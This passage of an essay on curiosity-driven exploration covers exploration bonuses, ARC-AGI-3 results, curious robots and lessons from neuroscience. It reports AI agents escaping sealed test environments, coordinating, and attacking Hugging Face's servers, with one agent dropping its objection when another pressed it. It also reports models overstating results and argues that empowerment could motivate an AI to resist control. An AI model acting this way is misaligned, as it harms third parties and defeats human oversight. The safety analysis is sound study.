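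The bias disappears when the result of an action does not depend on the agent's current situation, for example when each batch of material starts afresh. In that case, the reward approaches the true information gain over long sequences, and the trained policies explored well. The theorem rules out an exact match in every setting, but a slightly biased reward may still be good enough to use.

### Paying a model for unusual answers

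Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves it less to learn from. Developers therefore sometimes add an exploration bonus during training. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count how often the model had produced each kind of answer. They converted answers to codes and counted those, but most answers ended up with the same or neighbouring codes. They turned instead to the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own tokens:

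bonus = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens, so the bonus is the average surprise per token. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω and α are weights, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r. Without the limit, a model could earn more by writing strange but wrong answers. With both weights at 1, κ at 2 and a reward of 1 or −1, the totals would be:

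| | Familiar answer (0.11 nats per token) | Unusual answer (0.69 nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.50 |

Training therefore encourages unusual correct answers and discourages confident mistakes most strongly. The researchers also reduced ω as training went on. The method, which includes a second kind of bonus, raised scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by about three percentage points.

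There are many variants of these bonuses. *ExTra* (2026) measures how much a model's lines of reasoning differ in meaning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists others based on upper confidence bounds and on random network distillation, the method that did well at Montezuma's Revenge. *Count Counts* (2025) uses estimated counts but ignores irrelevant novelty, such as code written for a mathematics problem when the model cannot run it. It also limits the total bonus, because too many bonuses can lead to aimless exploration.

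Amayuelas and colleagues object that a bonus like Dai and colleagues' measures the model's output and not the world. The bonus uses the formula for surprise, but applies it to the improbability of a sentence the model wrote. The model could raise its bonus by phrasing a stock argument oddly, much as the agent with the remote control could earn reward by changing the channel.

The objection is right about what the bonus measures, but in a mathematics problem the agent's action is its answer, and the only feedback is whether that answer is right. Trying something unusual and seeing whether it works is a reasonable way to explore there, whether or not we call it curiosity. The objection has less force against Dai and colleagues' second bonus, which rewards the model when several trained estimates of an answer's reward disagree. That bonus depends on uncertainty about how the checker will respond,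 not on how odd the wording is.

### Planted solutions

In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on simple bandit problems described in text. Most combinations of model and prompt explored badly, often settling on one option early and never returning to the best one. Only GPT-4 did well, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and included a summary of past payouts. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

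Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, ran a different kind of test. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, then recorded whether the agent saw it and whether it acted on it. On a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In 97.5% of runs on a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b read that a command would return the full solution, but it called that command in only 0.5% of runs.

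The researchers used another model to check whether agents that saw a solution but didn't use it had suspected a trap. It found no suspicion in what the agents wrote, and in most cases they never mentioned the solution. The agents could understand the solutions, since they solved far more tasks when the researchers put the solution in the prompt. More reasoning raised use of the planted file on the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, even though it improved their overall results.

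These agents were clearly poor at noticing things they were not looking for. Whether they lacked curiosity is less clear, because a model may have learned in training to leave answer keys alone and may not write down its reasons. The experiment covered only three models, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, solved fewer than half of the original tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about current agents in general, but that generalization is too broad for late 2026.

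### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an agent in an unfamiliar puzzle game without telling it the rules, the goal or what the controls do. For each level, as *Memento 3* (2026) sets out, the score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a typical person needs and a is the number the agent needs. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

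At first, the leading models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. On July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model set a record of 30.2%. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the results as of December 4:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
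|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The performance gap between the two is good evidence that retaining what the agent has worked out matters a great deal for success in these games, but it does not show that the model's weights have to change.

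With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. That rules out blind trial and error, but it doesn't show that the model chose actions in order to learn from them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the count includes both learning a game and carrying out a plan. If a person took 20 actions to work out the rules and 30 to reach the goal, an agent that took 20 and then four would use 52% fewer actions without exploring any better.

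In another setup, where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that checked its predictions about a maze against what happened. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents that must state a prediction with every batch of actions. On the 25 public games, this system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%. The system also had a memory and a world model that the agents wrote as code, so the predictions may account for only part of the gain.

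Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system that tests hypotheses about a game with short runs of actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that remain available after the context ends. The system trains no weights on the test games and has no learned exploration policy, yet it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. As described, it meets the conditions on prediction, updating and retention, and nearly meets the condition on acting to learn. Much of this depends on the program surrounding the model, but Amayuelas and colleagues apply their conditions to the whole system, so the program's contribution should count.

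But the games don't test the hardest part of curiosity. They are deterministic, so every surprise comes from something the agent could learn. An agent seeking surprise would therefore make the same choices as one seeking information gain, and no agent can get stuck at a noisy TV. Each game also has a built-in goal, even if the player has to discover it. The agent that invented games and built temples on a virtual island came closer to choosing what to investigate, but a single case of unprompted activity is weak evidence that it was trying to learn anything.

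### A prize problem and a training method

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This shows that agents can make a major discovery on a question people had chosen. The agents did not need to meet the fifth condition, because the question was already famous.

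It provides much less evidence about the other four. If all the agents ran throughout, they put in about a century of combined work. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there was a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and a computer could have picked out the correct attempt. Agents that shared what they learned and chose each step for the information it would provide could have produced the same proof, so the result is consistent with both explanations. The origin of the approach is also disputed: the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

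Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration underlie both this proof and success at ARC-AGI-3. Solving a hard problem plausibly requires these abilities, but listing them does not show whether the exploration was random, directed or curious.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results.

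Curiosity seems likely to help with this task. Training experiments cost money and give noisy results, so it matters which one an agent runs next, whereas a proof checker can cheaply reject any number of bad proofs. But the models may have failed for reasons other than a lack of curiosity, such as having too few good ideas or misreading their own results. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task, so finding the idea was not the only difficulty.

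## What the neuroscience of exploration could teach designers of AI agents

Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals explore, which makes their brains an obvious place to look for better algorithms. But a practical lesson for designers depends on four premises:

1. Animals explore better than artificial agents in some respect that matters.
2. Neuroscience can identify how they do it.
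3. The method would also work in a machine.
4. Designers would not find it sooner without studying the brain.

All four have to be true of the same method.

### Where animals still have an advantage

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as people. The leading language models could barely play those games that spring, so the games are now weaker evidence that people explore better than programs. Adults also got further in Crafter than curiosity-driven programs that had far more practice, but the programs had to discover what trees were for, which the adults already knew. It would be fairer to compare people with a language-model agent that starts with such knowledge.

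The advantage is clearer where experience is slow to gather and mistakes do real damage. A program can play a million games and restart after each death, but a kitchen robot has only one body and can break things around it. Slides from a March 2026 workshop at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) include "The robot does not know how to explore" in a list of current robots' limitations. One line on a slide is weak evidence, but animals clearly do explore with one body and no restarts.

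Human curiosity is an imperfect model for AI agents, because people tend to linger over random pictures and questions with random answers.

### What experiments on brains can identify

To copy a method from an animal, a designer needs to know which parts of its behaviour make the method succeed. Neuroscience News' *Biological Brains Outpace AI in Learning, Thanks to Structured Exploration* describes a good example from research by Sebastian Lee and colleagues. Mice that have explored an arena remember the edges of obstacles and use them as subgoals when they flee to a shelter. When the researchers used neural stimulation to interrupt runs towards an obstacle during exploration, the mice did not learn the subgoals.

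A reinforcement learning agent with two learning systems reproduced the mice's behaviour. That supports the explanation, but a designer would also want to know whether such an agent learns escape routes faster than one that explores differently.

Most of the recordings in earlier sections identify a quantity in the brain rather than a method. For instance, the early dopamine response to new pictures fades much as a count-based bonus does. That finding is valuable to neuroscientists, but engineers already had count-based bonuses. They are likely to learn more from findings that do not match their algorithms, such as the threat signal that makes mice back away from new objects.

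### Six drives in generated mazes

Whether a drive works in a machine depends on the machine's surroundings and on what its designer wants. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested this by simulating agents with six intrinsic rewards. Four were novelty, surprise, information gain and a form of empowerment. The fifth, the *maximum occupancy principle*, rewards the agent for unlikely events and for varying its own choices. The sixth, *successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration*, favours states that are easy to reach from the agent's current position but hard to reach from elsewhere, such as the far side of a bottleneck.

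The researchers judged the agents by three possible purposes of curiosity: discovering every state, building an accurate world model, and visiting all states equally often. Equal visits matter in a changing world because an agent that sees everything once and then stays in one place will miss anything that later appears elsewhere.

A program generated mazes of 100 states, including four "rooms" of 16 closely connected states. The researchers ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each class.

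| Class of maze | Special feature | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Novelty, surprise and information gain discovered states about equally fast |
| Sink | 50 extra one-way routes into one room | Novelty discovered states fastest |
| Source | 50 extra one-way routes out of one room | Surprise and information gain built better world models than novelty |
| Stochastic | Actions in one room lead to a random neighbouring state | Surprise and maximum occupancy kept agents in that room |
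| Mixed | One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain had an advantage in building world models |

Novelty was best for equal visits in every class.

The differences follow from how the agents learned. Before an agent tries an action, it gives each of the 100 states a 1% chance of coming next. One try raises the estimate for the state it reaches to 50.5%. By the formula used earlier, that try gains 1.64 nats of information, and a second try with the same result adds only 0.06. An agent seeking information therefore has reason to try every action once, including the many that lead to the sink.

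A novelty-seeking agent that knows a way to a rarely visited state tends to take it and leave other actions untried. This keeps it out of the sink, but it can miss whole branches of a maze. Novelty was one of the best drives for discovery when the states formed a single line, but one of the worst when the researchers arranged them in a tree.

Empowerment did badly everywhere. The agent assumed an untried action could lead anywhere, so it expected to have no control in unexplored places and stayed in familiar ones.

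Gruaz and colleagues then tested the drives in 135 more classes of maze. Information gain was usually best for discovery and world models, and novelty for equal visits. They also tried a combination:

r_int = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the agent almost always did about as well as it did with the best single drive, whatever the maze and purpose. The combination also did very well at collecting extrinsic reward. This is useful to a designer who does not know what kind of world the agent will face.

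But the agents could count all their states, and the researchers tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each case. An agent that sees video frames has to approximate both quantities, which leads to the problems described earlier. The result is good evidence that a mixture works, but engineers had both drives long before these simulations, so it isn't evidence that they needed neuroscience to find it.

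The simulations help explain why novelty best accounted for people's choices in the 61-state experiment. The environment had a single path and traps that sent people back to its start, and seeking novelty works well under those conditions. Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating an earlier experiment of this kind in a maze with many branches, where a preference for novelty would hinder people more.

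### Curiosity as a product of its environment

If the best drive depends on the environment, evolution should have given animals drives that suited their own environments. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Barto and Jonathan Sorg simulated this process in 2010. They searched through possible reward functions, let agents learn from each, and scored each function by how well its agents fed themselves. Barto cites these simulations, among others, to support the idea of a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward.

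In one simulated world, boxes held no food during the first half of an agent's life, but the best reward functions still rewarded opening them. Agents with these functions spent that time opening boxes, which would have seemed pointless to an observer who saw only the first half. When food appeared, they already had the skill to get it.

Dubey and Griffiths (2020) reach a similar view in *Understanding exploration in humans and machines by formalizing the function of curiosity* by asking what problem curiosity solves. Psychologists and engineers had both proposed drives to seek out novelty and prediction error. Dubey and Griffiths argue that a rational agent explores whatever would most increase the usefulness of its knowledge, and that either drive can approximate this well.

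Suppose a mouse expects to pass a familiar junction 100 times tomorrow and a new one twice. Inspecting the familiar junction would raise its chance of turning correctly there by 2 percentage points, which is worth two extra correct turns. Inspecting the new one would raise the chance by 50 points, but this is worth only one extra correct turn because the mouse expects to pass it only twice. The mouse should therefore inspect the familiar junction. If it expected to pass both equally often, inspecting the new one would be worth 25 times as much.

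These accounts explain why animals might be curious in different ways and weaken the case for copying any particular animal's curiosity. A designer can specify the environment and the purpose, then search directly for a suitable reward. The reward that evolved in mice may be a poor choice for an agent that reads documents.

### Curious robots that learn commands

A team at OIST tested curiosity in simulated robots and published the results in *Science Advances* in July 2026. The preprint is Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. Their robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera. Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push red pillar left", which made 180 possible commands. The researchers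 trained ten robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

The robots received separate rewards for obeying the command, moving in varied ways and being curious. The curiosity reward was the KL divergence between a robot's beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensations after and before each observation. Training adjusted the world model to reduce this divergence and the policy to increase it. The robot therefore sought out observations that its model could not yet predict, and the model then learned to predict them.

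| Robots | Training rounds | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Not curious | 60,000 | 41% |
| Not curious | 120,000 | 80.8% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training the robots needed, though Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that robots without it could eventually reach the same abilities. This may save little time in a fast simulator, but it could save months with a real robot.

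OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes robots knocking objects over halfway through training, although no command required it. This play was unusually instructive because a tutor's voice named any of the possible goals a robot achieved, even if the command had been something else, so an accidental push came with a correct label. Robots that were also curious about this voice did better than robots curious only about sight, touch and the position of their arms. A household robot would rarely have a tutor who named what it did so consistently.

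Curiosity was not enough for the robots to generalise well when the language was too simple. When there were only 48 possible commands and the robots trained on a third of them, their success on the rest fell to 29%. The small vocabulary gave them too few examples to learn that verbs, colours and shapes can combine freely.

The curiosity reward comes from active inference, a theory of the brain, so the result supports the claim that a method from neuroscience can work in a machine. However, the reward is a form of information gain, which Houthooft and colleagues had already used in 2016. The main comparison was between robots with curiosity and robots without it. To show that the brain theory added something, the researchers would have to compare their robots with ones driven by random network distillation or by disagreement between networks.

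Experiments with infants have not found the same benefit from choosing what to learn. In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some infants aged 20 to 23 months controlled what they learned about through eye tracking, while others learned passively. Both groups learned new words well, according to Lancaster University's *New paper on curiosity and word learning in infants*. The task may have been too easy to reveal an advantage. Choosing which word to hear also gives infants much less freedom than knocking things over to see what happens.

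### Networks that choose their own lessons

A University of Cambridge project based its model of curiosity on infants. *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (Bownds, 2026) reports that Poli and colleagues studied how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored. They then built similar curiosity into recurrent networks that learned 20 cognitive tasks and chose which task to practise. The networks also worked under physical constraints like a brain's.

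The trained networks reproduced features of the adult human brain's layout and of how its connections develop. They could also handle new cases by combining things they had learned. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity helps produce complex brains rather than just resulting from them.

Bownds cautions that a network can reproduce selected features of the brain without developing as the brain does. It also matters how much each factor contributes to the resemblance. For example, a limit on long connections can make a network more modular regardless of what it is trained on.

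The interesting result for designers is that the networks learned to combine skills. Designers would also learn something from an infant-like rule for choosing tasks if it worked better than the rules engineers already use, such as practising whichever task shows the most learning progress. The infant-like rule may be nearly the same as the learning-progress rule, since infants in related experiments tended to look away when there was little more to learn.

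### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then a simpler method that uses far more computation does better. Sutton calls this the *bitter lesson* and gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In the strongest form of the argument, the built-in knowledge eventually does harm, because it makes a program more complicated and less able to benefit from faster computers.

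The lesson for exploration would be to stop designing curiosity by hand, since even a correct insight from the brain would give its discoverer only a brief advantage. Training on many tasks can produce directed exploration without any intrinsic reward, as it did in the largest networks tested by Flimm and colleagues. Designers who want an intrinsic reward can have a computer search for one. In 2020, Ferran Alet and colleagues searched a large space of small programs for curiosity algorithms. They found two new ones that performed at least as well as published human designs in settings ranging from grid mazes to simulated walking robots.

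The history of exploration methods fits this argument fairly well:

| Method | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling | Statistics |
| Information gain and empowerment | Information theory |
| Rewards for novelty and surprise | Psychology, with formulas from statistics and information theory |
| Learning progress | Computer science and developmental psychology |
| Exploration learned from task reward | Machine learning |
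| 3M-Progress | Recordings from zebrafish |

Designers of AI agents have taken a lot from psychology, including the study of trial-and-error learning from which reinforcement learning grew, but very little from brain recordings. The table's only clear example of a contribution from brain recordings is 3M-Progress, and its designers showed that it makes a simulated fish behave like a real one, but not that it helps an agent do anything useful.

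The usual counterexample is DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as partly an echo of dopamine-based learning and of *replay*, in which the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, rehearses past experience. But Long-Ji Lin had already used a form of replay in reinforcement learning by 1992, before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Replay also helps a program learn from experience it already has rather than explore, and the Atari program explored using epsilon-greedy.

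The bitter lesson is weakest where more computation cannot replace experience. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that more data of the same kind cannot always separate cause from correlation. Students who spend the least time on homework may get the highest grades, but no number of such records will show whether spending less time would help a struggling student. An agent can find out by intervening, as people do from childhood when they test hypotheses through play. This is a good argument for agents that explore, but it favours lessons from human behaviour and does not depend on neuroscience.

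*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* replies more specifically that, of the three parts of AI it identifies, engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. It is plausible that evolution tested many rewards that engineers have never considered. But a search like Alet and colleagues' could explore rewards too, if its designers know what to search for and can simulate enough lifetimes to score the results.

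### Four things designers might borrow

Animals seem to value information and reward separately until they are close to a choice, and agents using random network distillation already do something similar. Keeping the values separate is useful in practice because someone can turn down curiosity in a trained agent and its choices will change immediately.

In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) go further and propose that the agent never add the values of reward and information. It should seek information when information is worth more than the available reward, and otherwise seek reward. Suppose option A offers 3 units of reward and 3 of information, B offers 5 of reward, and C offers 4 of information. An agent that adds the values chooses A, with a total of 6. An agent that follows the switching rule chooses B, because the highest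 reward (5) exceeds the highest information value (4). The rule has no explicit weight β, but the agent still needs a scale on which to compare reward with information. Gruaz and colleagues' agents collected reward well with a simple sum of drives, so the benefit of switching is unclear.

Threat and bodily need could limit an agent's curiosity, as they do in mice. Medical Xpress (2016) describes experiments by Krashes and colleagues in which hunger seemed to outrank competing drives. A robot's low battery could similarly take priority over exploring, and strain on a joint could serve as a threat signal. Such limits would help programs that keep moving around a deadly skull because it is novel. But Mantiuk and colleagues got part of the benefit without a threat signal by adding empowerment to curiosity, which helped their agent discover more states per death.

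Copying the mouse's wariness exactly would also be risky. A mouse becomes less wary of an object after several harmless visits, which makes sense for most objects. But suppose each visit to some part of a computer network has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. About 37% of agents would make 100 visits without causing one, and by then they would have lost almost all their wariness. An agent that can do serious damage needs some limits that stay in place no matter how many harmless visits it has made.

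People become more curious about a subject after a satisfying answer. This kind of learning is less new to engineers, because a program that learns values for its intrinsic reward already comes to prefer the kinds of places where it has earned that reward before. The searches by Singh and by Alet went further and learned the reward itself. They needed many simulated lifetimes, so they resemble evolution more than anything that happens in one person's brain.

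Drives could also change with age. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide early exploration and control may matter more later. Designers already reduce exploration bonuses as training goes on, but a simple version of the idea needs no fixed timetable. *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (Oudeyer and Smith, 2016) describes how infants' own activities create and select what they learn from. A child who is drawn to whatever is learnable at the time will pass through stages because earlier skills make later ones learnable. OIST's robots began to play halfway through training and then moved on to quick, accurate work, though their reward formula did not change with age. A useful test would compare a fixed timetable with a drive that fades only as the agent learns.

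Of the four, brakes look the most promising, because the animals behave better than the programs and standard curiosity rewards don't include a brake. Engineers can see the need for one by watching a program die repeatedly, but studying the brain could give them a good rule for when to apply it.

### A few wants in a large brain

A different proposal is to copy how the brain keeps control of its own learning. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Zador argues that a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. The human hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and many other needs, makes up about 0.3% of the adult brain's volume, according to *Book review*, an essay on Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*.

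Zador's motivating example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test in environments that were supposed to be sealed. The agents broke out and began communicating, and roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but dropped its objection when another urged it to continue.

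In Zador's terms, the agents knew their actions would do harm but did not care, meaning only that they contained some representation of the harm and that it did not affect their behaviour. Zador suggests building AI in which a few wants have lasting control over behaviour, as hunger does in an animal.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed account of how this might work. As *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a world model and makes plans. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly innate rules that determine what the learning subsystem gets rewarded for. It rewards exploration and play as well as food and warmth.

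Innate rules cannot mention things that an animal has yet to learn about. Genes can make a child flinch at a sudden loud noise, but they cannot specify the neighbour's dog. Byrnes proposes that circuits called *Thought Assessors* bridge the gap by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do:

1. A dog barks, and the child's innate circuits produce a flinch.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from neurons that represent the dog, the garden and the weather. It strengthens the connections that helped predict the flinch and weakens the rest.
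3. The child later thinks of crossing the garden, which activates the neurons for the dog.
4. The assessor predicts a flinch, the steering subsystem responds as if to a threat, and the plan becomes less attractive.

This resembles the way a light comes to predict juice, except that there may be hundreds or thousands of predictions besides the one for reward. Fruit flies provide some support, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that respond to different combinations of features. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor. The bird has apparently learned a standard and uses it to reward itself. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

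A survey of the mouse brain also found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits a steering subsystem full of specialised rules, but those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could need many cell types too. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's hypotheses as not fully worked out. It adds that the account may have little to offer AI safety if large language models are enough to produce general intelligence, though Byrnes doubts that they are.

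### Drives that misfire

Animals' drives offer little reassurance to designers of AI agents, because a drive can have lasting control over behavior and still be harmful. An addict's drug seeking is an extreme example. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression as possible failures of the brain's internal teaching.

An agent can also satisfy a drive in ways its designer never intended. A reed warbler has an innate urge to feed the open mouth in its nest, so it will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's own eggs. Similarly, a surprise-seeking program can keep watching a noisy TV without learning anything from it. A capable agent with Thought Assessors might also learn to produce whatever thoughts make the assessors predict something good, without making it happen.

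Innate wants don't always determine what people do, either. People go on hunger strike for causes that no gene could specify. Curiosity can also override concern for safety. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. An agent with a strong exploration reward might similarly put other people at risk to learn something.

Choosing what an agent should want is harder. Hunger is relatively easy to specify because a body can measure its own energy. To restrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a drive would have to respond to unauthorised harm to strangers, and no simple sensor detects that. On Byrnes's account, designers could start with simple social signals and let assessors extend them to abstract cases. Nobody yet knows which signals make people want to help one another. Neuroscience could teach designers this,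 and they are unlikely to learn it from mathematics, but the research has to be done before anyone can build such a drive into an agent.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. When he launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

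People keep producing new languages, inventions and arguments, so it is hard to learn everything about them. An AI that valued future knowledge would have a reason not to destroy humanity, because extinction would end that supply of new things to learn.

An AI that found people interesting would not necessarily care about them. Neuroscientists find larval zebrafish fascinating, yet in experiments they hold the fish's heads in place and make their swimming useless. Curiosity might give an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but the AI might learn more by confining them or experimenting on them. It also would not necessarily need all eight billion people if a smaller sample taught it nearly as much.

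None of the formulas for these drives contains a term for whether people are well. Information gain shrinks as people become predictable. Surprise can be greater in a disaster than in an ordinary week, and a novelty-seeking AI would soon get little reward from people who lived peacefully in the same way for centuries. Empowerment could even give an AI a reason to resist human control, since people who can switch it off limit what it can do. A designer who wants an AI to care about people's well-being has to add a term for it and make sure the reward for curiosity cannot outweigh it.
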